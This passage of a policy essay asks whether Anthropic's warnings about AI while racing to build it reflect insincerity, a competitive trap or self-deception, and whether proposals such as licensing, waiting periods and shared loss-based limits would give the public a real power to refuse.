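A company would warn about AI while racing to build it if it were insincere, if it were sincere but could achieve nothing by slowing down alone, or if it deceived itself about how careful it is. If all three explanations make this behavior equally likely, observing it should not change anybody's mind about which is right, and any judgment has to rest on the details.

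If Amodei were insincere, he would call for restraint when he risked little by doing so and avoid anything that let outsiders contradict or stop him. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, saw Anthropic's support for a global pause in June as insincere. He told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The tiny delays and the redactions fit that reading. But an insincere company would probably not invite in evaluators who then reported that it had understated its own acceleration. Nor would it ask for the government to have the power to halt its training, unless it was sure that no such law would pass. Because a veto is likely, it is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic was sure of this. The actions of Anthropic's lobbyists when a strong bill comes close to passing will be better evidence of its sincerity than any essay.

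A company in a trap would do little on its own and much more with others. That fits the gap between 14 days alone and 60 to 90 for everyone, as well as the commitments dropped in February. It also fits Anthropic's condition in June for a pause, that "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries stop too (Fortune, 2026). A recent exchange with OpenAI fits as well. The loss figures that impressed Zarkesh came with a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve and an offer to work on shared measures. But he sees drawbacks in relying on loss. For example, it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in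 which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay under the limit and still build a much more capable system.

The trap explains why Anthropic keeps up with its rivals, but not why it tries to lead them. Amodei says it does so because a leader has more influence on safety. Mowshowitz describes this as racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages other companies to do both. He also notes that Amodei has admitted a company in second place can still influence the others.

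How hard it is to slow the AI race depends partly on what the people in it say. Amodei rejects an outright ban and calls even a pause infeasible, chiefly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that America is serious, and try hard for an agreement. He would resume only if China was determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His plan might fail, but it takes Amodei's fear about China into account. Amodei has criticized the belief in inevitable doom as self-fulfilling, but a leading developer's announcement that nobody can pause may be self-fulfilling too.

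If Anthropic were deceiving itself, its close judgment calls would keep favoring the company. This charge is hard to refute because almost any decision to continue can be made to fit it. A fair test is to have informed outsiders judge the same evidence. METR did this for the August risk report. It agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and about how openly the company had described its acceleration. On both points, Anthropic had taken the position that suited it. Two cases are too few to prove a habit, but they are what Coxon and other former employees would have predicted.

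These explanations are compatible, and the record best fits a mixture of the last two. Anthropic's leaders seem to believe their warnings and to face real competition. They also seem to overestimate how much their precautions achieve and underestimate how much room they have to slow down. Outright insincerity explains less of the record, though Anthropic's response to the next serious bill in Congress could change that assessment.

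### Proposals that let somebody refuse

A slowdown could make everyone safer even if nobody asked their permission. To answer the objection about consent, a proposal has to give the people at risk, or someone who represents them, the power to say no.

Risk assessments and embedded evaluators, like the prospectus, only inform people about the danger. Waiting periods reduce the risk, and Amodei hopes the extra time will allow public deliberation. But deliberation amounts to consent only if the public can refuse. Lawsuits at best compensate people after a disaster.

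The second principle differs because it would let a public authority block a model. Its effect would depend on how Congress wrote the law. If a company could go ahead unless an agency objected, an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by doing nothing. Requiring companies to get a license first, as nuclear plants must, would come closer to permission. Lifland expects bitter disputes over what counts as an unacceptable risk but supports the blocking power because the alternative is to let companies judge the risks of their own work.

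Whether the fifth principle answers the objection depends on who sets the limit. If companies choose it among themselves, the people imposing the risk will have agreed only with one another. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace. That position is better, but it was also convenient for OpenAI, because its rival had just called for a coordinated way to slow down.

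None of this would satisfy someone like the hunger striker Guido Reichstadter, but it would secure Americans' consent in the way democracies usually do. It would not secure the consent of people in other countries. Even an agreement between the United States and China would cover only about a fifth of humanity, and China's government is not elected. Other countries would have to join, as they did with the treaty against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. International coordination is the third step of Amodei's September plan, and Lifland complains that the November essay hardly mentions it.
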